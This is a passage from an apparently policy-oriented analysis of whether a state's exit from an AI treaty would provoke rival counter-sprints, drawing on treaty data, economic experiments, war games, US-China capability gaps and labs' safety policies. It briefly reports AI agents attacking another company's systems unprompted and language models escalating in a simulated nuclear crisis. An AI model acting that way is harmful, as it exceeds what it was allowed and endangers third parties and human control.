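The criteria for survival are also easy to meet. An organisation counts as surviving if it has at least three member states, keeps a secretariat and holds a full meeting at least once every ten years. An AI treaty could meet these criteria while the United States and China were both outside it and racing to develop AI.

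Three of the five organisations that ceased to exist after losing a powerful member dealt in commodities. Members of such organisations often agree to limit supply to keep prices up, and the agreement loses much of its value if a big producer stops taking part. Australia mined 30% of the world's bauxite, the ore of aluminium, when it announced in 1991 that it would leave the International Bauxite Association. The association also lost other important members and later dissolved. Commodity agreements resemble an AI cap more closely than most of the sample does, because each member's restraint is worth less when a large rival abandons its own. However, the commodity organisations were also in trouble because governments had turned against price controls in general.

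### How governments and voters treat a leaver

Members may react to an exit by turning against the leaver instead of copying it. Schmidt compared how the other members and similar non-members behaved towards the leaver before and after the first exit from each treaty. In the seven years after an exit, members ratified 7.9% fewer of the treaties the leaver belonged to than expected from the comparison with non-members. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means 29 fewer ratifications out of an expected 368. Exits by major powers had a larger effect, and exits from security and economic treaties also damaged cooperation on other subjects.

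This is a real drawback, but a government that expected AI to give it a decisive advantage would be unlikely to stay in a treaty to avoid it. Access to chips would matter much more to that government, and ratification records can't show whether the other members would cut off its supply.

France's withdrawal in 1966 from NATO's agreement on the status of foreign forces shows how the remaining members can unite after one leaves. President Lyndon Johnson told American officials not to retaliate, but some of them and their West German counterparts still sought concessions to punish France. Schmidt argues that France's isolation also made other deals easier to reach, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which France did not join until 1992. France remained an ally, so its exit gave the others little reason to arm against it.

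A country's exit can also influence voters abroad. Walter (2021), in *Brexit Domino?*, distinguishes an encouragement effect, when the exit appears to go well, from a deterrence effect, when it goes badly. Britain's difficult departure from the European Union was followed by greater support for the union in other member states, and the American exit from the Paris climate agreement did not set off strong popular pressure to leave in other countries. An exit from an AI treaty might look successful at first, because new capabilities could arrive before any accident. Governments might also decide on a counter-sprint long before voters formed a view.

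Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *After Exit*, examines why some institutions decay after the United States withdraws while others prove resilient, and emphasises the role of alternative leaders and the institution's own authority. If the United States left an AI treaty, the obvious alternative leader would be China, and if China left, it would be the United States. In either case, the state best placed to hold the treaty together would also have the most reason to start a counter-sprint.

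### What a test on arms treaties would need

Few of the exits in these samples are from arms treaties. Schmidt's data include 244 security treaties, a category broader than arms control, but only nine of the 222 first exits were from these treaties. About 4% of security treaties had such an exit, compared with 9% of all treaties. States may value security treaties more, or they may be more inclined to cheat on them, and the register doesn't record cheating.

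Most of the organisations in the samples also provide benefits that continue when one member leaves. When the United States leaves UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, the other members lose money and influence but are in no new danger, so they can wait for it to return. Many exits are bargaining moves. The United States threatened in 2018 to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and withdrew the threat before the notice period ended. The remaining parties to an AI treaty would find it harder to wait out a bargaining move that might be the start of a sprint.

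The samples are also selective. Governments negotiate treaties with exits in mind, and they may refuse to sign one that a single departure would ruin, or add terms that make departure less harmful. Existing treaties are therefore better able to withstand a withdrawal than a random set of possible treaties would be. An AI treaty signed in a hurry after a disaster might lack that protection.

A direct test would need a list of every arms treaty with three or more parties, including those that no state left. For each party and each year, researchers would have to record:

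- whether it left, suspended the treaty or appeared to be cheating;
- what weapons it built afterwards, and when it began preparing to build them;
- whether it was a rival of the leaver, could match it, or had an ally that would protect it;
- which wars and other shocks affected it.

They could then compare rivals of the leaver with other members facing the same shocks, and see whether the rivals left or built more.

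The main obstacle is the small number of cases. Even if no state had followed another out of any of the nine security treaties, the true chance of a follower could still be as high as 28% at the 95% confidence level. Adding suspensions and the treaties of the 1920s and 1930s would help, but very few of the extra cases would involve a departing state with a rival strong enough to race it.

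## Laboratory experiments and war games

Experiments can provide the repeated cases that the historical record lacks. Most of the relevant ones come from economics and test how people behave when someone in their group stops cooperating.

### How people respond to a free rider

Economists usually study whether people keep cooperating when others stop by having them play a public-goods game. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) uses a version in which four players each get 20 tokens and choose how many to put into a common project. A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it, while a token in the project pays 0.4 to each of the four players, or 1.6 in total. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32. If one player keeps all 20 tokens and the others still contribute everything, that player earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. If nobody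 contributes, each earns 20.

In one public goods experiment, 44 participants stated in advance how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three members of their group. They played only once, so they could not gain by building a reputation. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more, and about a third were free riders, who gave nothing regardless of what the others did. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and found much the same pattern.

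A conditional cooperator resembles a remaining party that will stay in the treaty only as long as the others do. One free rider can be enough to drive down contributions across a whole group of conditional cooperators. If three of the four players always match the average that the other players gave in the previous round, and the fourth gives nothing, the three give 20 tokens each in the first round, then 13.3, 8.9, 5.9 and 4.0. None of the three wants to free ride, but each counts the free rider's zero in the average. In a group of ten, the nine others would still be giving 12.5 tokens each in the fifth round, because one zero has less effect on a larger average.

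Contributions in real groups can decline even without a committed free rider, because many conditional cooperators give slightly less than they expect from the others. A decline caused by a free rider would stop if the remaining players ignored the free rider and matched only one another. Some members of an AI treaty could ignore a minor state's exit in this way, but China could hardly ignore an American sprint.

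The experiments probably understate how strongly a close rival would want to respond. A player who keeps contributing alongside one free rider earns 24, still more than the 20 that everyone gets without cooperation, and so lacks the motive of self-protection that a state has when its rival sprints. But a player who stops contributing keeps some money, while a counter-sprint is expensive and adds to the danger. These experiments are therefore more useful for predicting exits than for predicting sprints.

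Punishment can reverse the decline in contributions. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players pay to reduce one another's earnings after each round. Players punished free riders heavily, even though they gained nothing materially by it, and they punished the largest shortfalls most. Groups that could punish came close to full cooperation, while contributions without punishment fell towards zero. This supports the view that the remaining parties might sanction a state that leaves, even at their own expense. But the experiment shuffled players' identities between rounds, so a punished player could not take revenge on a particular person, whereas the United States or China could retaliate against any state that cut off its chips.

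### Known and unknown danger points

In an ordinary public-goods game, each missing contribution does a little harm. A treaty against a catastrophe may work differently if crossing a threshold brings disaster. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how much it matters whether players know where that threshold is.

Suppose ten players can avert a catastrophe by contributing 100 units between them. Each player loses 1 for every unit they give, and would lose 20 in the catastrophe. If nine players have given 10 units each, the tenth will give 10 to avoid losing 20. Nobody gains by dropping out, because the group would then fall short of 100 units and the catastrophe would happen.

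If the required total is instead equally likely to be any value between 50 and 150 units, each extra unit contributed within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 0.2 units to the player who contributes it, so a self-interested player gives nothing. But it is worth 2 units to the group, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which all ten players would be better off if everyone gave.

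Barrett and Dannenberg's participants behaved much as this reasoning predicts. When they knew the threshold, they were almost certain to avoid the catastrophe. Uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do made little difference, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay made cooperation collapse. Participants could make proposals and pledges before contributing. With a known threshold, they largely contributed what they had pledged, but with an uncertain one, they pledged less than they had proposed and then contributed less than they had pledged.

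The change can be abrupt. In the example above, giving is worthwhile for each player only if the range of possible thresholds is less than 20 units wide. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that behaviour in the laboratory was very sensitive to uncertainty near such a dividing line. Research that narrows the range might therefore do little for cooperation until the range falls below the line, and then increase it greatly.

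*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that every group succeeded when players knew the threshold, and that groups did especially badly when players didn't even know the probabilities. Groups did better when players signaled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly. AI is a hard case because nobody knows what level of capability would lead to a loss of human control, and experts disagree on the odds. The results suggest that better evidence about where the danger begins would do more to keep members in an AI treaty than further warnings about how bad a catastrophe would be.

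A treaty's cap would not by itself be evidence of where the danger begins. Negotiators can set the cap at 10²⁴ operations, but a government that thinks the real danger begins at 10²⁷ will believe it can safely go well above the cap.

The comparison with climate change is also limited because a single AI developer might cross a dangerous threshold alone, whereas emissions add up across countries and one country's exit moves the world only part of the way. If the remaining parties knew that the leaver was about to cross the threshold, their restraint could no longer prevent the disaster, and they would have to stop the leaver instead. If they knew that the threshold was still far off, they could race up to it and then halt. Knowing where the threshold lies would therefore make the final stage of a race less likely, but it might not prevent the first exit.

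### An experiment on racing and safety

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes an experiment closer to AI. The analysis covers 338 people, recruited online, who played in pairs as companies competing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The risk of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version.

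Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time. The share was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% in both of the other versions. When the maximum risk was 60%, two players who chose Unsafe in all nine rounds, the expected length of a game, would tie and expect about 27 units each, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe. Many pairs therefore took risks that left both players worse off.

Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% didn't make players more careful, and a player's general taste for gambling didn't predict Unsafe choices. The more interesting results come from analyses the researchers chose after seeing these failures.

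The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. This resembles the matching behaviour that a counter-sprint requires, but some of the apparent copying may reflect differences between pairs. The evidence is weaker in a model that allows for some pairs being riskier overall. For players who had just chosen Safe themselves, the multiplier on the odds falls from about 1.9 to 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Treaty exits can likewise cluster without any state following another.

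The effect in the title is weaker still. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe when both players had just chosen Safe, but this result was barely significant. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were behind were less likely to choose it again. The experiment therefore gives only limited support to the idea, from Stafford and colleagues' model, that a competitor who is behind takes risks with unsafe technology to catch up.

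The game also leaves out two things that matter after an exit. The players had never agreed to be safe, so no one broke a promise or left a treaty. And a setback hurt only the company that suffered it, whereas a disaster caused by one state's AI could harm its rivals too.

### War games about AI races

War games are less controlled than laboratory experiments, but they offer more realistic choices and better-informed players. The best-known war game about AI races is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which teams play governments and AI companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that a game usually has four teams, such as China, the United States, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and takes four to five hours.

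*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. Races were a recurring source of instability. Players repeatedly negotiated international agreements, but these were often fragile. Cyberattacks and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

These are facilitators' observations of games that varied in many ways at once, so they can't show whether an agreement failed because one team left or because a crisis had already made several teams want to leave. The designers also built the game to explore AI races and gave the teams competing interests, so frequent racing is partly a result of the rules.

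*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, in which participants played senior American officials advising the president. The players first learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. Then an American company announced that it had reached that level and asked for government support. The scenario had no treaty, but the players faced much the same choice as a state that remains in a treaty and discovers another state's sprint.

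Players disagreed about what to do. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured the most aggressive responses, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures. This belief corresponds to a high value for winning in Aarne and Petrie's model, where it made states more likely to defect.

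Players suggested speeding up the American programme by increasing investment, loosening energy regulation and giving AI companies access to classified data. They also wanted to check whether the Chinese timetable and the company's claim were credible. A government in the same position might spend part of its response delay checking this, or prepare to sprint while its experts checked.

Two Moonshots therefore shows that a rival's sprint doesn't push every adviser towards a counter-sprint. It can't show how often a government would hold back, because the players advised a president who never had to act on their recommendations. China's decision was also scripted, so no Chinese team could respond to an offer of restraint.

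The exercise belongs to a larger series, for which Girven, writing for RAND, counts 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. Other published scenarios concern different crises. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report ten exercises on a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants, and Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report four on rogue AI agents.

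#### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers can run many more games if language models replace human players. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had three leading models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than they produced compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give in or withdraw, even under severe pressure.

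This is evidence that matching is a common response among these models, at least in a story about a nuclear confrontation, but it is much weaker evidence of how governments would respond. The models had learned from human writing about strategy and crises, so they may have reproduced what leaders do in such texts. Repeated games with the same three models also aren't a sample of many different governments. A leader in a nuclear crisis must respond within hours or days, while a state that remains in an AI treaty could prepare quietly, negotiate and delay its decision for months.

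### A game about a first exit

No published experiment or war game tests what happens when one state leaves an AI treaty and several others must decide whether to stay, but researchers could build one mostly from existing designs.

A war game about a state leaving an AI treaty could have six teams. A and B would be rivals with most of the world's chips, C and D would be A's allies, and E and F would be unaligned states with little computing power. The treaty would have to benefit its members, because players have no reason to keep to it if the rules reward only the winner of a race. All the teams would know that AI above the treaty's cap could cause a shared catastrophe, but not at what level, and the organisers could reduce that uncertainty in some sessions.

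After several rounds of ordinary cooperation, the organisers would have A leave in a randomly chosen half of the sessions and stay in the rest. They would also introduce a war in half of each group. Comparing sessions with and without A's exit would show how many further exits it caused, and comparing sessions with and without the war would show the effect of a common shock. The organisers could later vary the notice period or let inspectors reveal how fast A was progressing.

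The games would record teams' other choices as well as withdrawals. In each round, every team would secretly decide how much to spend on preparing for a sprint, training above the cap, sanctions and safety testing. Team B might stay in the treaty and cheat, or team C might leave and give its chips to team A. The game would also have to continue long enough after A's exit for patience to succeed or fail.

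The main practical obstacle is the number of sessions needed. If B would sprint in 40% of sessions without A's exit and in 70% with it, the organisers would need about 84 sessions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the average size of a RAND session, that would take roughly 2,260 player hours, about 60% more than RAND's whole series. Players within a session influence one another, so adding people to each team would not make up for running fewer sessions.

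Most of these sessions could be run with students at low cost, and a smaller number with serving or former officials would show whether experience changes the results. The officials should include Chinese as well as Americans, since Americans playing China may base its moves on their own fears about it. Even then, players would not risk losing a real election, war or control of an AI system, so the game would be better at measuring how an exit changes players' choices under known rules than at predicting how likely a real government is to sprint.

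## Current data on AI gaps, computing power and safety under competition

If the United States or China left an AI treaty today, only the other could match its sprint. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and the closest challengers were Chinese.

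Computing power is just as concentrated. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their sample of large AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries had the remaining 10%. Their sample covered only a fraction of the world's chips, but American companies also plan to spend far more than a leading Chinese competitor. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI investors, planned to spend $53 billion over three years. The four American companies' planned spending averaged about nine times as much per company per year.

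China could still mount a serious sprint because it makes its own AI chips. Chinese designs took 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon planned to make 500,000. Each chip is well behind Nvidia's best, and Chinese factories struggle to make them in volume because they lack ASML's most advanced machines. Chinese companies partly compensate for the weaker chips by wiring many of them together.

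France has the strongest claim to be a third contender. Mistral's Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, a level that American models had passed between June and September 2024. That put it roughly 8 to 11 months behind, with a wide margin of error. Britain hosts much of Google DeepMind, but the lab belongs to an American company. Chatham House, a London think tank, says AI could become more multipolar as governments spend more on defence and on technology they control themselves. But it expects smaller countries to do better at applying and spreading AI than at building the most advanced models, for which they lack the money and infrastructure.

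Under a treaty cap as low as the 10²⁴ operations in the MIRI draft, France, Britain or Japan could train models as large as anyone's, so more states would be level on the day one left the treaty. They would still lack the chips to keep up once that state went far above the cap.

A sprint between two states could also involve more than two competing teams. The United States has at least three developers near the frontier (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) and China has at least four (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai). In the safety model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous. The danger would therefore depend heavily on whether each government merged its companies into one project or let them race one another as well.

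### How far behind China is

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap is the time since an American model first reached the level that Chinese models have now.

China's measured lag is smaller just after a strong Chinese release than just before the next one. Alibaba's Qwen3 thinking model scored 145.3 on the index in July 2025, just above the 144.6 of a Gemini model that Google had released at the end of March, so China was about four months behind. Leading Chinese models released in September, November and December all scored within a point of Alibaba's, so by December the gap had doubled to about eight months.

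The lowest prominent estimate comes from the Asia Society, where Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months, down from an earlier 12 to 14, but gives no method. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI's average reaches back to 2023, while Graylin was writing in 2026, after a batch of strong Chinese releases.

Most of the rest probably comes from the choice of tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) measured Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on two indexes. At its release in July 2026, it was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, using a preliminary score. Agent tasks and fairly short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and coding was among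 Kimi K3's strengths. In advanced mathematics, it was still behind an American model that was seven months old.

Other estimates from that summer are closer to Epoch AI's. Kimi K3 was about six months behind in cyber capabilities in an American and British government test, and Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, estimated that China was six to eight months behind overall. American companies have released stronger models since July, so even these figures may be out of date.

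Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which is easy to misread because it can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6% behind in June, compared with 10 to 15% over the previous year. On Epoch AI's scale, Kimi K3 scored less than 3% below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI found that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate the difference was equal to nearly four months of progress.

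#### Looking forward instead of back

Almost all of these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A lead is the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's current level, which is longer if the follower is improving more slowly. On scaling01's trend lines, Anthropic's public models were gaining about 18 points a year and Moonshot's about 14. At those rates, a backward gap of seven months corresponds to a lead of about nine.

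scaling01 also estimated a forward gap directly. Anthropic gave a limited release to a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. The trends of the fastest Chinese developers would bring them to its level in nearly nine months, and the trend for China as a whole would take 11.

Mythos Preview also shows why gaps measured between public models are unreliable. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it from 24 February, but the public could not use a model of similar strength until Fable 5 came out in June, three and a half months later. A comparison of public models in May would have missed it. Chinese developers may hold models back too, but many publish their best work to win users, so public figures are more likely to understate the American lead than overstate it. During a sprint, there might be no public models to compare.

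### How soon a counter-sprint could start

By Finke's figures, a state that first had to build data centres would need at least four months, or about 12 for a gigawatt-scale site. The United States and China wouldn't have to wait that long because of the compute overhang.

A government could order companies to turn chips that serve users over to training. Suppose it gathered 100,000 Nvidia H100s. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might use 40% of that. Together they would do about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day, which gives these times:

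| Training run | Operations | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| The cap in the MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | 7 hours |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 19 days |
| xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145 days |

Epoch AI labels the estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but even large errors would not change the conclusion that a state with this many chips could exceed the cap in an afternoon and train a GPT-5-scale model in under a month.

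American data centres already hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, according to Chan. China could assemble comparable computing power from its own production. Huawei and Cambricon plan to make a total of 1.25 million chips in 2026. If each chip had only a quarter of an H100's computing power, a third of that output would equal about 100,000 H100s.

Redirecting chips from serving users to training can be difficult. The chips may be scattered across many sites, while ordinary training needs very fast links between them. Distance matters less for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, because separate sites can produce the attempts. The chips' owners would also lose revenue and customers, so a government would have to pay or compel them.

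A counter-sprint could thus begin within weeks, but results would take longer. Engineers would need training data and a plan, and they would be out of practice if the treaty had also restricted research. Having its own chips running might not reassure a government whose rival already had a new model.

### What followers copy

A follower can imitate published methods, hire engineers, steal code, or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. McGuire describes distillation campaigns that send a target model hundreds of thousands or millions of queries. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, partly with data distilled from American laboratories' models.

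Experts disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese AI companies. McGuire thinks it lets them get a large part of an expensive training process almost free. Chan agrees that the distillation campaigns are serious but says they can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations. Graylin doubts that copying explains most of China's progress, since about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated there. But talented researchers can also benefit from distillation, so the size of China's workforce doesn't show how much of its progress comes from copying.

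How much of China's AI capability comes from copying matters because an American sprint would cut off much of that copying. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, including through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They ask what would happen to the gap if American developers slowed down. The same question applies to an American sprint in which the best models stayed inside secret laboratories and outsiders could not query them.

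A follower eight points behind on Epoch AI's index and gaining 14 points a year would need about seven months to reach the leader's present level. If a third of its gains came from copying, and secrecy ended the copying, it would need more than ten months. Nobody knows the real share, but gaps measured while American companies sell access to their models probably understate the leads in a secret race.

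Secrecy is hard to maintain, however. Graylin mentions reports that unauthorised people gained access to Mythos, and the accidental leak of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A state intelligence service would be a more serious threat. If it stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), its government would have that model at once, but would still have to learn how to build the next one.

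### Faster research and small leads

The best public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluation group, spent 11 weeks with access to the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI.

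METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Success on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

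How faster development affects a lead depends on who speeds up. If both sides double their speed, a follower that was seven months behind needs three and a half months to reach the leader's present level, but the gap in ability stays the same. If only the leader speeds up, its lead keeps growing.

When the gap between AI models shrinks in months, some of the apparent catching up may simply be faster progress at the frontier, which makes the same gap in points equal fewer months. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been eight points behind the best closed ones on average, and Epoch AI puts that at four months. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, eight points would have been almost seven months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also reports a four-month gap for Chinese open-weight models, based on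 a study by Mozilla.

If AI progress runs at twice its old speed, a four-month lead represents as much progress as an eight-month lead did before. Leaders in Washington or Beijing who measured the gap only in months could badly underestimate how far ahead a rival was.

A sprinting state's rivals might not be able to judge its AI capabilities at all. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could accelerate other developers. A state in the middle of a sprint would presumably show its rivals much less than a company that had invited evaluators in.

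### Illustrative delays and leads

Rough numbers can show what these data imply for an American exit that China answers. The lead when China's counter-sprint begins is the lead before the exit, plus the response delay multiplied by how much faster the United States moves. All of the inputs are illustrative:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese response delay | 1 month | 3 months | 8 months |
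| American lead before the exit | None | 9 months | 11 months |
| American speed compared with China's | Equal | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| American lead when China starts | 1 month | 13 months | 27 months |

In the low case, the cap has brought the two countries level and China has chips and plans ready. The middle case gives China three months to confirm the American sprint, decide and redirect chips. It uses the nine-month lead and relative speed implied by scaling01's trend lines. The high case assumes that China takes four months to notice a secret sprint and four more to build a data centre, while AI speeds up research only in the United States. Because this case combines three setbacks for China, it is best read as an outer limit.

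If China left the treaty instead, it would begin nine months behind in the middle case. After sprinting alone for three months, it would still be six months behind when the United States started its own sprint. If the treaty had first brought the two countries level, China would be ahead by three months of its own work at that point. The United States, working 1.3 times as fast, would catch up ten months after it started.

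On current data, an American counter-sprint would probably erase a Chinese lead, but a Chinese one probably wouldn't erase an American lead, so the prospect of being overtaken should deter Beijing more than Washington. This depends on the difference in speed, which chip export controls help to maintain. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as chip controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. If Chinese factories meet their targets, the difference could shrink within a few years.

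### Whether competition has thinned safety margins

Nobody publishes a measure of developers' safety margins. The clearest evidence is in the companies' own policies, some of which explicitly depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, sets out the safeguards that a model with dangerous capabilities must have. It also allows OpenAI to lower those requirements if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards. The company reasons that the world would then already be in more danger and its own safeguards could do less about it. Before making the change, OpenAI would have to:

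- confirm rigorously that the other developer had done this;
- judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the change in public;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

This is close to the escalator clause in the naval treaties. It permits a limited response to something a competitor has actually done, and the last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. But the least careful developer still determines how far the others can lower their safeguards. If one company's safeguards rate 40 on some scale and everyone else's rate 80, every company with a clause like this could drop to just above 40. Each might correctly judge that its own change added little risk, but the combined risk could still be large.

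In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. In a 2024 revision, it added that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argues in the new policy that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong protections, this could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that stopped would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier.

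OpenAI's clause takes effect only after a competitor has acted. Anthropic changed its promise in advance because it did not expect others to stop, much as a state may leave a treaty that it expects another member to leave. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts this, since only a developer with a large enough lead can be careful without being overtaken.

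A company can weaken a promise without weakening its safeguards. Anthropic's new policy added regular reports on the risks of its models, and a company that no longer expects to keep a promise may do better to say so than to break it later. Anthropic may also have given up the commitments partly because capability thresholds had proved hard to measure, and METR's work suggests that they are. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. When the evidence is this unclear, a company under pressure has a reason to interpret it in its own favour.

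#### Signs of movement the other way

Since September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, has publicly argued that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well.

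His plan had three steps. Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree to limit the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own, which is also the step that would slow it down the least. The limits on progress depended on others joining.

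Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that the evaluators have begun work. He proposes laws that include speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely, and says Anthropic has voluntarily taken the first steps towards them. He still rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

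Amodei also argues that competition can raise standards. When a particular safety practice leads someone to join Anthropic, the company asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Models of racing mostly leave this out because their teams compete only for the prize, not for staff or customers. However, Amodei heads Anthropic, and his account reflects well on the company. This kind of pressure also works best for practices that don't slow a company down much.

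Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the September essay. He is sceptical of letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead commercially when it called for a slower pace. A leading company can have honest reasons to slow down and also benefit if its competitors have to slow down too. In late November OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back. Nobody can yet compare these statements with what the companies do.

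Laws are firmer evidence. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. A similar law takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. These laws make it harder to abandon a safeguard quietly. But California lets developers change their frameworks if they publish the new version with a justification, so its law would not stop a company from lowering its safeguards because a competitor had done so.

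### Companies under national law and states outside a treaty

AI companies' experience supports part of the argument about states. Developers that say they care about catastrophic risk have made their restraint depend on what their competitors do, and one withdrew a promise because it expected the others to keep going. Governments that distrust one another would probably find unilateral restraint at least as hard.

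But some differences between companies and states make restraint harder for states, and others make it easier. A state that falls behind may fear for its survival, whereas a company loses revenue and staff, so the state has more reason to cut corners. However, a state leaving a treaty normally has to give notice and explain itself, while a company can change a voluntary policy overnight. Competition law can also hinder restraint between companies. Amodei says some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult without government support. Governments face no such obstacle when they negotiate with each other.

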